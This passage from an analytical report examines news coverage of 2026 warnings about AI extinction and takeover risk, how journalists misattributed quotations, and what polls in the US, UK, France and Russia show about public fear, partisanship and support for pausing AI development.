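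Further down, Dellinger also quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would stop people from living normally, because they were "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage such as a major war. Four days later, Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, cited the Gizmodo article but attributed Shlegeris's statement to Christiano. Channel 24's *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026) repeated the mistake in Ukrainian, naming Wilkins's publication, Futurism, as its source.

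The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, was more precise than the remark behind it, which Christiano made in a podcast recorded after the lectures. Constantin quoted him as saying the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%. Someone who still believed that could say the same thing, since 4% is four times 1%, but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He cited new evidence, though, so he had probably become more worried. Constantin did report that he spoke as a private citizen, and that he wanted laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft.

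Anyone could check the "dead or enslaved" quotation because the organisers had put the lecture online, but only people who were at The Curve can verify the laboratory employee's remark that it was December 2019.

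## What the coverage did to public opinion

Several pollsters asked Americans about human extinction from AI in the autumn of 2026, and the share who seemed to fear it ranged from a third to nearly three-quarters. Much of that spread came from differences in the questions.

### How the question changes the answer

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Within two weeks, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked how great a risk there was of AI causing human extinction, and only 33% called it a high risk, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, since concern is unlikely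 to have fallen by 40 points so quickly. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" cause it, but would hardly call the risk high.

A Politico poll from mid-September falls in between. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans (63%) saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Only 37% called the risk significant or the outcome almost certain. That is close to ABC's 33%, so the two polls roughly agree on how many people think the danger is great, although their headline figures are 30 points apart. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) went further than Politico's figures support, since people who call a risk moderate may not be terrified of it.

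Pollsters have to repeat a question to measure change, and Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare. The earliest American result below comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and YouGov repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a later survey with almost the same wording. The Yahoo News result comes from SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and the Russian result comes from Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026).

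| Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | How concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | The same | 43% |
| Survey reported by MarketingProfs, November–December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | Almost the same | 36% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
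| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults (about half of them for some questions) | How high the risk is of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high |
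| Russian Field, 3–6 November 2026 | 1,800 Russian adults | Are fears that AI's further development may escape human control "rather justified or rather exaggerated"? (translated) | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated |

Only the three results from 2023 and 2024 are comparable with one another. The Russian question is about losing control, which people might survive.

### Why so many people were already worried

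The coverage of September 2026 didn't create the public's fear that AI could threaten humanity. About eleven months before Jacob Coxon resigned, a majority of Americans already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. An earlier YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

Earlier coverage may have helped create public concern that AI could cause human extinction. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and that year only 5% picked robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported a sudden jump after six years of tracking and connected it with the warnings then making headlines. But ChatGPT had also come out by then, so the poll can't separate the effect of the headlines from that of the product.

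The American series began twelve days after the date of the pause letter, when the warnings were getting heavy news coverage. By the end of 2024, concern had fallen ten points, which is more than sampling error would explain. We would expect such a fall if coverage sustains concern. Two years of using chatbots without anything terrible happening might also have reassured people, though familiarity doesn't generally seem to do so. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. However, frequent users may also have read more about the dangers.

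Many people also disliked AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026) reported a March Quinnipiac poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities and nearly two-thirds thought it would make education worse. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* described King's College London research, published in May, in which 41% of the British public said they were afraid of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also gloomier about it in other ways. When such people agree that AI may destroy humanity, some may be expressing a general dislike of AI rather than a particular view about superintelligence.

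People also agree rather easily that something may wipe out humanity. In the 2023 poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. The result for alien invasion is a reason not to take the others too literally.

### What changed in September

SmarterArticles says that the September coverage "did move the numbers", but the post's evidence is the rise from 53% in the Yahoo News poll to 63% in Politico's. Yahoo asked whether destruction was likely, while Politico asked how great the risk was. This difference in wording could account for the whole ten-point rise, because a person can think a risk is moderate without thinking the outcome is likely.

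Quinnipiac asked both before and after the September warnings whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% that September. Opinion of AI therefore worsened considerably in the year before March and hardly changed between March and the end of September. The margin of error in March was 3.3 points, so a small rise since then is possible. The question could also miss a change in the fear of extinction, because someone who has just come to fear that AI will kill them may still expect it to help with everyday tasks.

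According to Pew figures cited by SmarterArticles, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI also rose gradually, from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026.

According to the summary of YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals is large, but the same three years included a change of president, the fights over data centres and the break-in at Hugging Face. The evidence is compatible with Coxon's post having had anything from no effect to a fairly large one. To isolate its effect, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question in late August and again in late September.

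The public is much less likely than columnists to see the warnings as a sales pitch. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone believe it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. Public First asked people in France the same questions that week and got almost identical results. According to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, 49.2% thought the people at the laboratories who warn of extinction were sincere, and 25.4% suspected marketing. That share rose to 34.2% among those aged 25 to 34.

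People can believe that AI leaders are sincere without trusting them. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who believes a chief executive is frightened of what he is building may trust him less for continuing to build it.

### Agreeing and caring

People can tell a pollster that AI may end humanity and still rarely think about it. Pollsters call an issue's prominence in people's minds its salience, which often predicts behavior better than agreement does. SmarterArticles argues that the salience of extinction is very low because AI was not among the 16 domestic worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey, where healthcare ranked first. But Gallup chose the list, so AI's absence doesn't show how many people would have picked it. A better test would be to ask people to name the country's biggest problem in their own words.

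Polls that compare extinction with other dangers of technology are more informative, and extinction ranks low in them. In ABC's poll it came last of the five risks for which The Pulse of NH gives figures. Far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) or increasing inequality (54%). In March, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. When Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous agents harming it, 52% chose humans and 33% chose the agents. Someone who takes extinction seriously could still reasonably rank the risks this way, since they may think job losses much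 more likely.

The best evidence that the coverage changed behaviour comes from a British poll by Opinium in late September. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reported that almost one in four people, including about a third of those aged 18 to 34, said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. The vast majority had only cut down. However, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) had reported in July, before any of this coverage, that 42% were deliberately limiting their use, largely because of privacy and security. Some of them may have cited the warnings to Opinium only because they were the most recent reason to limit their use. People are also poor judges of why they do things, so records of how often they opened a chatbot would be more reliable. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*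 found that half of Britons were still using AI every week.

SmarterArticles treats people's continued use of chatbots as a sign that their belief in extinction is shallow. It may be shallow, but continued use is poor evidence of that. A person who quits loses something useful and reduces the risk of extinction by almost nothing, and Coxon himself told people to carry on.

Protesting takes more effort, and few people have done it. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in February 2026, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest yet about AI safety. A photograph above Portside's *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI* (2026) shows protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters on 20 October, after the September coverage, with signs reading "Freeze AI Now". Anthropic's share sale drew another protest in November.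 These events show that there is a core of activists, but hardly that most of the country is mobilising.

An effect on votes is also hard to find. Data centres were a key issue in the midterm elections, but opposition to them isn't a good measure of fear of extinction. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026), calls the two "distinct channels of opposition directed at the same thing".

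Voters can quickly start to care about an issue they had ranked low. In a discussion published by The Argument, its director of political data compared AI to abortion. Before Roe v. Wade was overturned, he said, polls had barely shown how much its end would hurt Republicans in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI. On that view, another break-in that hurt ordinary people could affect an election more than warnings would.

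### Which messages persuade

MIRI and its critics inside the movement have argued for years about whether blunt warnings work, mostly without experiments. The obvious test is to randomly assign people to read a blunt extinction warning, a milder one or nothing, and then ask whether they support a pause. Researchers would need about 1,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups. They could also vary the messenger at random, attributing the same text to Amodei, Hinton or a senator.

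Existing experiments test related questions rather than the effect of the coverage itself. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's ratings of that risk, so such messages can have at least a small, immediate effect. In 2023 YouGov asked three groups about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% among those who got only the question, 61% among those who also read an argument for a pause, and 60% among those who read arguments on both sides. A short argument evidently made little difference, perhaps because most people were already in favour.

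Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, a study of 2,774 British adults, tested five policy messages. Participants turned a dial from 0 to 100 as they listened to show how persuasive they found each moment. The messages that scored highest named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages with no named actor or concrete plan did well while people were listening but "collapsed on reflection" and divided people by party.

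Diffusion's messages were about policy, and a warning of everyone's death may work differently. If the same pattern also holds for extinction, Coxon's post had two of the elements, since it named the companies and said what might happen to the reader, but critics complained that it lacked a remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty as the remedy, though many reviewers found it hard to believe in. Neither Diffusion nor Hoes and Gilardi compared blunt warnings with softer ones, so their results don't support either the claim that bluntness backfires or MIRI's belief that it works.

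### Trump, Congress and the parties

President Trump had said he worried that America might lose the AI race. On 14 September, Clubic reports, he went further and called the extinction risk a hoax on his social network. Yet by the end of the month he had tech leaders at the White House signing what he called a "constitution" to police themselves.

Members of Congress from both parties expressed alarm, but they didn't agree on a remedy. Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both responded to Coxon within two days. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, want to ban superintelligence and pause frontier development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. They announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so coverage of the resignation can't have prompted it, but it probably gave them a larger audience when they formally unveiled the bill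 on 23 September.

Voters of both parties wanted more regulation than Trump did. In ABC's poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. But most Americans told CBS News that the country must develop AI faster than China, which is Trump's main argument, and very few wanted to stop AI completely. Support for a pause depended partly on the options offered. When Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down.

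The parties differ less about the danger than about what to do. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down Politico's results by 2024 presidential vote. Among both Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. But Harris's voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump's were almost evenly divided, 44% to 40%. A voter who thinks AI is dangerous may still want development to continue because he thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be worse.

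Concern about the danger appears to be splitting along party lines. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on how concerned Americans were about AI overall. By March 2026, Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov they were concerned about a technology ending humanity. In ABC's October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The YouGov and ABC questions differ too much to compare the size of the gaps, but a gap existed before Trump used the word "hoax".

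YouGov's comparison with 2023 suggests that the division between liberals and conservatives arose because liberals became more worried. Conservatives were about as worried in September 2026 as they had been three years earlier. Trump may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried too, or liberals may have turned against AI partly because he and the heads of the AI companies had become allies. By October, 26% of Americans trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 19% trusted Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. The two parties had been about even in April.
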